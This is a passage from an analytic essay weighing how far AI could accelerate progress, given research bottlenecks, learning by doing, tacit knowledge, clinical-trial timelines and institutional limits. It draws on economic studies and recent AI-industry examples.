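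The philosopher David Thorstad collects similar figures from other fields in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet crop yields grew more slowly. Not all of this shows that ideas became harder to find. Regulators, for example, now demand far more evidence about a drug than they did in the 1950s.

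The chip figures show how quickly a single improvement could wear off. An 18-fold rise in 43 years means the effort needed doubled about every ten years. Suppose AI quadrupled the effective research effort once, and effort then stayed flat. Progress would start at four times the old speed, but researchers would also use up the easier ideas four times as fast. After about 11 years, they would have made 21 years' worth of progress and would be back at the old speed. To sustain a faster pace, research effort has to keep growing, and the optimists believe AI will provide that growth.

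### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If history had sped up tenfold in 1925, people would have landed on the Moon in 1929.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. When they wrote, developers were cutting the computing needed to run a model of given ability about tenfold a year, and the computing available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before, even if the copies became no more intelligent. They think AI will probably match the combined research effort of all human scientists within two decades, and perhaps within one. After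 that, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

They accept that ideas get harder to find and that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. After allowing for both, they estimate that making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, growth in computing slows and AI does not speed up its own development, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over a decade, it grows about ten-million-fold, which is enough in their model for more than 300 years of progress.

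The calculation so far assumes that research consists only of thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. AI would still exceed this higher requirement by a factor of 1,000.

This allowance is the weakest step. It assumes that ten times as much thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In Benjamin Jones's model, it often cannot. If AI takes over only a quarter of human research tasks, research can go at most four times as fast as it does now, whether thinking grows 10,000-fold or ten million-fold. The result then depends much more on the share of tasks AI can do than on how much thinking grows.

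MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect experiments not to hold progress back so much. One is that total progress is an average over all fields. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could amount to a century's worth. This is true if one counts discoveries, but much less convincing if progress means longer lives or higher incomes, because people need food, housing and medical care as well as better software.

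They also argue that abundant thinking would make each experiment far more useful. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to planning them and analysing the results. But as in the puzzle of the faulty part, there can be a point beyond which more planning doesn't reduce the number of experiments needed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's best reply is that the number of experiments would increase. AI could direct people who now do other work to build laboratories and run tests, and robots could later take over from them. In Benjamin Jones's terms, this increases both the budget and the share of tasks that machines perform, the two changes that can raise the limit. A century of progress in a decade would therefore depend on a great deal of building. People would have to build the first sophisticated robots, and MacAskill and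 Moorhouse accept that this stage would be relatively gradual.

### Do past bottlenecks predict future ones?

Optimists also question whether history is a good guide to the strength of bottlenecks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) notes that an economist ten years earlier would have recognized the building blocks of the weak-links model, and that nothing in it is specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern. But a task that held up the whole economy would be extremely valuable to automate, so inventors would concentrate on it.

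Inventors can make money by removing bottlenecks, but they always could, and the historical estimates of growth already include whatever they achieved. Expecting a break with the past means believing that AI will make inventors much better at removing them, or that the remaining tasks will be easier for AI than they were for earlier machines.

Coey gives some reasons to think so. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, so ideas don't get harder to find as quickly. It may also act as a digital worker. In the weak-links model, growth is slow mainly because the supply and skill of human workers grow slowly, but a company can add digital workers as fast as it can buy computers. AI that works alongside a person may also make that person faster at the bottleneck task. The model rules this out by assuming that machines improve only the tasks they perform alone.

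The data cannot yet settle the question because Jones and Tonetti's figures end before AI could do much general office work, in 2023 for the whole business sector and in 2017 for most individual industries. Their second simulation partly addresses this problem by modeling what would happen if AI did break with past trends. But Coey admits that listing possible changes to a model is far easier than building a better one.

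### When the research is on AI itself

Better thinking should help AI research more than any other field, because almost all of the work happens on computers. Unlike drug research, AI research also has the feedback loop behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which smarter machines design even smarter ones. Economists have shown that the explosion might not happen even if AI did all of the research, although Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

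Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total effort put into improving it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, the number of AI researchers grows too slowly to keep up with the increasing difficulty of the problems, and progress slows down.

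Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI did all AI research and r stayed in this range, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But this assumes that nothing else slows research. Besides thinking, AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power.

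Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether thinking can replace this computing. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This suggests that computing and staff are good substitutes, with an elasticity of about 2.6. In that case, many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computers by choosing their experiments better.

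The result reverses if useful experiments have to grow along with the models. A trick that improves a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need tests at close to full size. These tests became more expensive even as computing became cheaper, because the largest models grew so quickly. When Whitfill and Wu counted these tests instead of raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinkers achieve nothing without more experiments. A software-only explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

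Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. In practice, the speed-up depends on how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from tests on small ones. They can already do this for some purposes, and better reasoning might improve their predictions.

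A second difficulty is that many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. Improving efficiency alone leaves research limited by how fast people do the tasks that AI still cannot, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing thinly over more and more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

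Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold, and its plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli ran many simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments and for training new models, so 49 percent is too high if computing is a serious bottleneck.

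Both of these estimates concern what would happen as AI takes over most or all of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For the feedback to sustain itself, they calculate, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate, very roughly, that each point has added about 9 percent since programmers began using AI agents, and that this figure has been rising. On that estimate, the feedback in September 2026 was about 60 percent as strong as it needed to be.

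The feedback could also pass the threshold and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may be very fast at first, but it stalls once that step takes almost no computing, because the other step still uses half the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and it is another example of Amdahl's law, this time within AI research.

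They add that AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at other things, where it is harder to check whether an idea works. An explosion in AI research would therefore be very strong evidence for the weak version of the thesis. But it would speed up physical technology only if the new systems could take over the tasks that hold physical research back, and only to the extent that they could.

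Thorstad doubts that any such explosion would go far. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and thinks its proponents have not met the burden of proof. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, a machine's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Such a claim needs very strong evidence, and Thorstad argues that falling research productivity is evidence against it.

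The newer estimates weaken that last argument, because r already takes falling productivity into account. Ideas can get harder to find while the number of AI researchers grows even faster. But Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth remain, because an r of 1.2 measured over a few years of research does not show that r will stay above 1 while AI improves a thousandfold. The world's population, for example, had been growing faster and faster for centuries when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to it in 1960. The curve fitted well and reached infinity in 2026, but population growth began to slow within about a decade.

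## What can be learned only by building and using things?

Economists' models of research are mostly about new ideas, but many products keep getting cheaper and better for decades after the initial idea, as workers find quicker ways to assemble them and engineers see which parts break. Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* that intelligence is of little use without experience and data, among other things. If this experience comes only from making and using things, even a very intelligent AI could improve products no faster than factories make them and customers wear them out.

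### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that aircraft took less labour to build as a factory built more of them. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, the hours needed for the Nth airframe were proportional to N^(−1/3), so each doubling of the total number built cut the hours by about 20 percent. Economists have since found similar patterns for many other products and call the rule Wright's law. In its general form, the cost of the Nth unit is

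C₁ × N^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how steeply costs fall. If b is about 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. The table shows what happens to a company that has made 1,000 batteries, the latest of which cost $100.

| Doublings | Total batteries made | Cost of the latest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $80 |
| 3 | 8,000 | $51 |
| 5 | 32,000 | $33 |
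| 10 | 1,024,000 | $11 |

Ten doublings cut the cost to about 11 percent of its starting value, but the company must make about a thousand times as many batteries in total. If it made 1,000 a year, the first doubling would take one year and the tenth would take 512. If it doubled its yearly output every year, all ten would take about a decade.

Better thinking could reduce the number of batteries the company must make to reach $11. A new design that halved the initial cost would save as much as slightly more than three doublings of production. If engineers learned more from each battery, so that a doubling cut the cost by 30 percent instead of 20, the company would reach $11 after making about 76 times its original total instead of 1,024 times. Nobody has measured how much a better reasoner could increase the cost reduction from each doubling.

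The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced learning by doing into growth theory in 1962. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years with no significant new investment. Geanakoplos notes that Arrow also surveyed theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems, while repeating old ones teaches them little. If so, production is useful for learning mainly because it reveals new problems, and an AI that could foresee some of them would need less production to learn.

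### Does making more cause the fall in cost?

Wright's law describes how costs fall as total output grows, but it doesn't explain why. Falling costs may cause output to grow, since people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Costs may also fall because technology in general improves over time. When output grows steadily, the effects of experience and time are hard to separate statistically because both increase together.

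Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to get around both problems. The army ordered what it needed, largely regardless of price, and output rose steeply and then fell. Ford's production of one armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. In three sets of records, time accounted for 33, 54 and 60 percent of the fall in costs, and experience for much of the rest.

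Experience does reduce costs, but Lafond and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from practice and how much from research that grew along with output. Earlier studies they review give reasons for caution. At Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, productivity stopped rising when production slowed. In shipyards, better records of machinery showed that gains economists had credited to workers' learning came largely from equipment.

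A more recent study used a sudden policy change in China, which in 2016 limited its electric-car subsidies to cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers. Those suppliers therefore gained experience faster than their foreign rivals for reasons unrelated to their costs. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each doubling of a supplier's total output cut its costs by 9.2 percent, after allowing for general technical progress, larger factories and the price of materials. At that rate, ten doublings would leave 38 percent of the original cost, not 11 percent. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the study from Stanford's SCCEI, attributes 42 percent of the fall in battery costs from 2013 to 2020 to learning by doing and another 34 percent to industry-wide technology. The economists estimated these battery costs from car prices.

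In solar power, practice seems to have mattered much less. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, as labour did for Wright's aircraft. Modules cost $29 a watt in 1980 and about $1 in 2012. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) traces this decline to particular changes in the modules and factories. Research and development contributed most, partly by raising the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity from 8 to 15 percent. The clearest effect of practice, a reduction in faulty products thrown away, accounted for only about 7 percent of the decline. After 2001, the move to much larger factories contributed nearly as much as research.

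A learning curve can appear even when research causes nearly all of the fall in costs. *What's Experience Got to Do With It?* examined 221 chemicals made by one large company. Costs followed experience most closely for the chemicals the company had chosen for special efforts, particularly research on how to make them. That research mostly did not draw on production experience. The company expected to sell a lot of whatever it had already made a lot of, so a cheaper process for those chemicals was worth more.

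These results suggest that cognitive labour could contribute more than Wright's law implies at first sight. If research became very cheap, the chemical company could afford to look for better ways to make products it had barely begun producing. But any gains from larger factories would still depend on someone building them.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

People learn some things from practice that they can't fully put into words. This is called tacit knowledge, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. An AI that had read every book and paper would still lack any tacit knowledge they leave out.

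In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at the laboratories that tried to copy it. Such a laser is hard to build because, at that pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. But the laser was small, and the equipment cost at most £2,000. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reported that anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. *Changing Order* (Collins, 1985) reported that none of the scientists succeeded by using written sources alone, or by learning from a middleman who had not built one.

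One difficulty was that an important wire in the laser had to be short, because a long wire slows the electrical pulse. Some early builders made it short without knowing that it mattered, because they were copying a laser that had a short wire.

Other laboratories took even longer, about 20 years, to match Russian physicists' measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire (Collins 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*). The Russians hung the crystal from fine threads, and one of their papers mentioned a fatty film on the thread. But according to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), Western researchers struggled with various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across his nose or behind his ear.

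Each trick could be described in a sentence, but nobody knew that it needed describing. Someone might have worked out the first through better reasoning, since the effect of a long wire follows from ordinary circuit theory. The second would have been much harder to work out, because it depends on how a particular grease behaves between a thread and a crystal.

Collins also argued that some knowledge may be impossible to write down even in principle. For example, someone solving an equation has to know when two x's mean the same thing, and no list of rules covers every case. But language models learned how to use x from examples, and they now do algebra very well. A machine may therefore be able to learn a skill that nobody can put into rules, if it has enough examples. Very few records exist of people greasing threads, though, compared with the vast number of worked equations.

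Chip makers face the same problem on a much larger scale. Intel's engineers found that when they moved a manufacturing process to a new factory, changes that seemed harmless could reduce the share of chips that worked. In the 1980s the company began developing a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduces everything that might affect the process, even details of the pipework. Like the early laser builders, the engineers can preserve what works without understanding all of it.

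Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of memory chips and found that a company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one. Experience with earlier designs also carried over poorly to new ones. Lafond and colleagues note that Irwin and Klenow found that it helped in only two of the seven generations.

People can still transfer this knowledge by going to work where it is needed. In 2023 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC postponed production at its first advanced factory in Arizona from 2024 to 2025, saying it lacked workers with the skill to install the equipment. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan, where it had also trained American engineers. In October 2024 the head of its American business said that the share of usable chips in Arizona's early production was about four percentage points higher than at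 comparable plants in Taiwan. The transfer took years rather than generations, although reading the instructions would not have been enough.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Some researchers think there is a more fundamental difficulty than missing records. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang cite the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan, who holds that thinking is inseparable from having a body. On this account, thinking exists to keep a body alive, constantly adjusts to what the body senses and does, and builds its concepts from physical actions. If so, an AI that has only read about the world would lack the basis of ordinary understanding.

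Ramani and Wang combine this with the argument from tacit knowledge. They quote the writer Dan Wang, who points out that someone who has never cooked won't make a great dish even with a good kitchen and a very detailed recipe. They suspect that "pure, centralized, cerebral intelligence" has diminishing returns, and that AI may have to learn by doing in the real world. They find it hard to imagine anyone letting an AI practise some tasks, such as running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim.

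Systems trained mostly on text can now prove difficult theorems, so the strong claim that thinking requires a body looks weak. Such training can even help with physical tasks. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its robot model RT-2, which learned from web text and pictures as well as robot data, succeeded in 62 percent of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor. But people with bodies wrote the text, so these systems may still depend on those people's physical experience.

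The milder claim, that AI needs long experience in the real world, is harder to dismiss. In 2023 Ramani and Wang quoted forecasters who counted self-driving cars among AI's failures. Waymo's driverless cars are now evidence against that judgment, but Waymo needed years of driving on real roads to develop them, much as Ramani and Wang would expect.

Collins, by contrast, says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that doing science is more like learning a language or a culture than following formulas. Keith Taber, who reviewed Collins's 2010 book on tacit knowledge, explains that Collins thinks an important kind of it belongs to society as a whole, and that people can absorb it by taking part in society but machines cannot. This limit on machines looks less firm than it did in 2010, because language models have absorbed a good deal of culture from text alone, though they may still miss whatever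 people in a workshop never write about.

### Pooling experience and speeding it up

Developers can give every copy of an AI what one machine has learned, so an AI would not have to gain experience the way people do. If 1,000 robots practised a task for a year and pooled the results, each would have the benefit of 1,000 years of practice. Under Wright's law, that would be about ten doublings of experience, provided the robots met different problems.

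Human organisations already retain some of what they learn from experience and pass it on to new workers. Picker (2012), in *Learning by Doing*, summarises a study of a car factory where the defect rate halved with every tenfold rise in total output, a fall of about 19 percent for each doubling. A second shift, added later, started with fewer defects than the first shift had, and absences had little effect on quality, so much of the knowledge was in the equipment and procedures. But organisations also lose knowledge. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that past experience became less valuable over time and only partly carried over to a new model. Software can keep a skill indefinitely, but a skill learned on one machine may not suit the next.

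Sensors can also record what workers cannot explain. One journal already requires scientists to film their methods, according to Nature. A camera in the Moscow laboratory would have recorded the physicist's gesture, and an AI that compared many successful and failed measurements might have noticed that it mattered, though one film would probably not have been enough. A camera also cannot record how hard someone presses. Companies are now collecting such records in bulk. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled, equal to about 135 years of full-time work, and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

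Robots can also speed up practice, since a robot that runs day and night works more than four times as many hours as a full-time worker. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a model that learned from its robots' own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures.

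More hours of work do not guarantee faster learning. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) found that costs fall more steeply where people set the pace of the work than where machines do. Robots that improve with practice may do better than the machines of 1964, which did not learn, but practice cannot shorten steps that take a fixed time, such as a chemical reaction that lasts an hour.

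Use over many years is the hardest kind of experience to speed up. In 1954 two Comets, early British jet airliners, broke up in flight because repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. The designers had tested a section of the cabin through some 16,000 cycles of pressure, but they had first put it under much higher pressure, which happened to strengthen it. One of the aircraft broke up after fewer than 1,300 flights. Investigators then put another Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin, which burst within weeks, after the equivalent of more than 1,800 further flights. Investigators could compress years of use into a month once they knew what to look for, but they learned that from the crashes.

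Robot makers also learn from use which components fail. The company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory. The forearm failed most often, so the engineers redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

### How well does AI learn on the job?

Most AI systems do not learn from their work the way an employee does. Developers train a model and then stop updating its parameters, so whatever it works out during a task is lost unless someone saves it.

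Anthropic saw the effect in 2025, when it let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model offered a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. The shop lost money. By December 2025, newer models with better tools were mostly making a profit, which Anthropic partly credited to making them follow set procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Because the lessons were written into the procedures, the models did not have to remember them.

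Models can also write such notes for themselves. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere described a system called ACE, in which a model keeps a growing list of strategies that have worked and mistakes to avoid. On a test of using everyday apps, the model's average score rose from 42 to 59 percent with no change to its parameters. Within a single task, models can learn a good deal by trial and error, as they did in ARIA's small virtual worlds.

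Changing the parameters would make learning more permanent, but it can damage what a model already knows. In a 2025 study at MIT, a small model wrote its own study notes on a passage and then trained on them. It answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text, up from 33 percent. But as it learned new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Newer models have surpassed those used in both studies, and larger models may forget less.

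Developers can avoid some of this trouble by collecting experience from many users and retraining one shared model. Cursor, a company whose software suggests code as programmers type, said in September 2025 that it was doing this several times a day. Its new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Cursor can retrain this often because it finds out within seconds whether a programmer has accepted a suggestion, whereas a company with a new battery may need years to find out how the battery ages.

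## How far do laws and organisations limit what new ideas can achieve?

A company can start selling a better battery long before anyone knows how it ages, but a company with a new drug must first test it on people and persuade a regulator that it is safe and effective. Doctors and hospitals then have to start using the drug, and insurers have to cover it. Part of the delay is biological, because the body takes time to heal or develop side effects. The rest comes from rules and organisations, which people could in principle change.

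### From molecule to medicine

Researchers first look for a molecule that acts on some part of a disease and test it in cells and animals. Trials in people then usually run in three phases. Phase I is used mainly to find a safe dose, phase II to look for signs that the drug works, and phase III to gather firm evidence, often from thousands of patients. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

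The table shows how long each stage took for successful drugs between 2011 and 2020, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The last column gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023, from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

| Stage | Years | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 | 47% |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 28% |
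| Phase III | 3.3 | 55% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 92% |

The stages take 10.5 years in total. Only 6.7 percent of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market, so companies start trials of about 15 drugs for each one they sell. The regulator rejects few of the others, as most fail earlier. Phase II is the hardest stage to pass because it is usually when companies first learn whether the drug does much for patients.

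Suppose an AI could find the right molecule instantly. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies that each brought a biologic, a drug made with living cells, to market. The median time was 13.5 years from a company's first financing to approval, and 7.9 years from the first trial to approval. Instant discovery would leave about eight years, making the process about 1.7 times as fast. If we instead use the 10.5 years in the table and assume five years of earlier work, the process would be only 1.5 times as fast. Both figures slightly overstate the gain, because somebody would still have to test the molecule on animals.

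In 2026 Anthropic presented a model meant to help researchers design drugs ten times faster. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) points out that the same speedup at every stage would cut a process of 10 to 15 years to little more than one year. Speeding up only the five years before trials would save four and a half years.

An AI could also choose drugs that are less likely to fail. If it doubled the phase II success rate, companies would need half as many candidates for each approval. Patients with an untreatable disease would wait through fewer failures, although the trials of a drug that works would be no shorter.

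### How much of the wait is biology?

Figures from the health-data company IQVIA give a rough breakdown of the 10.5 years. The gaps between trials, when companies make decisions and prepare the next phase, added 17 months to a drug's development in 2024, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). These gaps grew by three months the next year, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, an IQVIA executive reports in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

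If each of three trials takes that long to recruit, recruitment takes 49 months in total. Adding 20 months of gaps and 16 months of review brings the total to about seven years. The other three and a half years cover setting up the trials, treating and monitoring patients after recruitment ends, and analysing the data. This split is rough because the figures come from different years and different sets of drugs. The seven years are also not all wasted, since patients who join early take the drug while the company is still recruiting others, and a rare disease may have few patients to recruit.

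For some diseases, though, biology determines how long trials take. Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of older people, has an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries. Ruxandra Teslo points out in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that 84 percent of phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two drugs for it remain in late-stage trials. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable even in frail people, so it must follow 10,000 to 16,000 patients for three to five years. This costs $500 million to $1 billion. Osteoporosis shows what might happen if AI made drugs much more likely to work without making trials any shorter.

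Teslo was responding to Amodei, who had speculated in an interview that trials might take only a year once AI designed better drugs. She replied that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. But the two are more closely linked than she suggests, because the number of patients needed to show that a drug works falls with the square of its effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Amodei has similarly argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. Cancer drugs offer some support for this. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports that drugs aimed at patients with a particular biological marker spent a median of 59 months in trials, compared with 94 months for other cancer drugs.

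Finding rare side effects requires testing a drug on many people, however good the drug or the reasoning behind it. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. Teslo adds that AI systems currently learn mostly from data on cells and animals, and will need data from many small early trials to predict what happens in people. Slow trials therefore also delay the AI that might make later trials more successful.

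### The case that institutions set the pace

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, extends this kind of argument to the whole economy. He had heard an engineer at a leading AI company suggest that advanced AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. The obstacles he lists are residents who don't want to pay more, unionised workers who fear for their jobs, a finance minister with other priorities and, in some cities, armed gangs that make money by reselling water. He argues that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

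The water supply of Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, supports half of this argument. In 1993 the city's water authority lost 72 percent of its water to leaks and theft, and by 2008 it lost about 6 percent. It used ordinary pipes and meters, and improved because its management collected unpaid bills, including those of powerful customers, and dismissed corrupt staff. So the city did not lack engineering knowledge. But a good plan for reform helped a great deal once someone had the power to carry it out, and an AI could help with such plans.

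Technology can also bypass an institution without reforming it. In many poor countries, people once waited years for the state telephone company to install a line, until mobile phones made the line unnecessary. Institutions that supply water are harder to bypass because water has to be physically delivered. Fukuyama also claims that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave in the real world. This goes too far, because aircraft designers already calculate much of what they used to test in wind tunnels.

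In a January 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, partly because he expected slow adoption in government, health care, education and non-profit organisations. He said these make up about half of the American economy. He also thought that human obstacles would matter more as intelligence became plentiful, as weak links do in economic models. However, organisations that adopt AI slowly may lose customers to faster rivals.

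The most systematic version of the argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy as separate steps. They expect the last step to take decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of one large steam engine.

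The essay also distinguishes between trying a technology and relying on it. In a 2024 survey, about 40 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The comparison with electricity is weaker where a company can adopt AI without replacing a building. A company can rewrite a procedure in a week, so the delay depends more on whether its managers want the change and on who would be blamed for a mistake.

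Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, argued in the Taipei Times in 2026 that when AI automates the early stages of discovery, people move to the steps that still slow progress, such as trials, manufacturing and approval. He also argued that AI would make people unnecessary only if it outperformed people who are using AI, which is harder than outperforming people alone.

### How slowly ideas spread between firms

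Even within one country, some firms use far better methods than others for years. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research suggesting that this matters more than a shortage of ideas. Between 1980 and 2020, the share of American workers who were inventors more than quadrupled, but productivity growth stayed weak. The usual explanation is that ideas have become harder to find, as they have for computer chips. Teresa Fort and colleagues tested this explanation with more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms now get at least as many ideas from each dollar of research as before and the link between a firm's ideas and its growth has stayed fairly stable, so something else has slowed all firms at once.

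Fort and colleagues did not identify what that was. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates think that ideas now spread more slowly from the leading firms to the rest, which is one possible explanation. It would also explain why fewer new firms appear and why large firms have gained market share, but an ageing workforce could explain part of this pattern. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, since a company can split one invention into several patents.

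A leading firm has no reason to give its methods to a competitor, even if, as a reader of the article objected, AI systems can simply copy what they know to one another.

Some firms lag because they lack advice, and cheap cognitive labour should help them. Starting in 2008, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave a group of large textile mills near Mumbai five months of free consulting on routine matters, such as recording breakdowns and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Many owners had not known about these practices or had not believed they would be profitable, though factories elsewhere had used them for decades. However, the consultants also spent months on the factory floor making sure that people followed their advice.

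### Thousands of flaws, few repairs

Ideas should be easiest to turn into results in software, because nobody has to build a factory or wait for a patient to recover. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in important programs. By November Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws and listed 7,349 of them in its public ledger.

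Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a review of Anthropic's ledger of software flaws by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. After he removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 flaws were left. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers and had yet to report another 193. It had marked only 217, about 4 percent, as fixed. Since Garrity's previous review in September, the ledger had gained 4,613 entries and 15 fixes.

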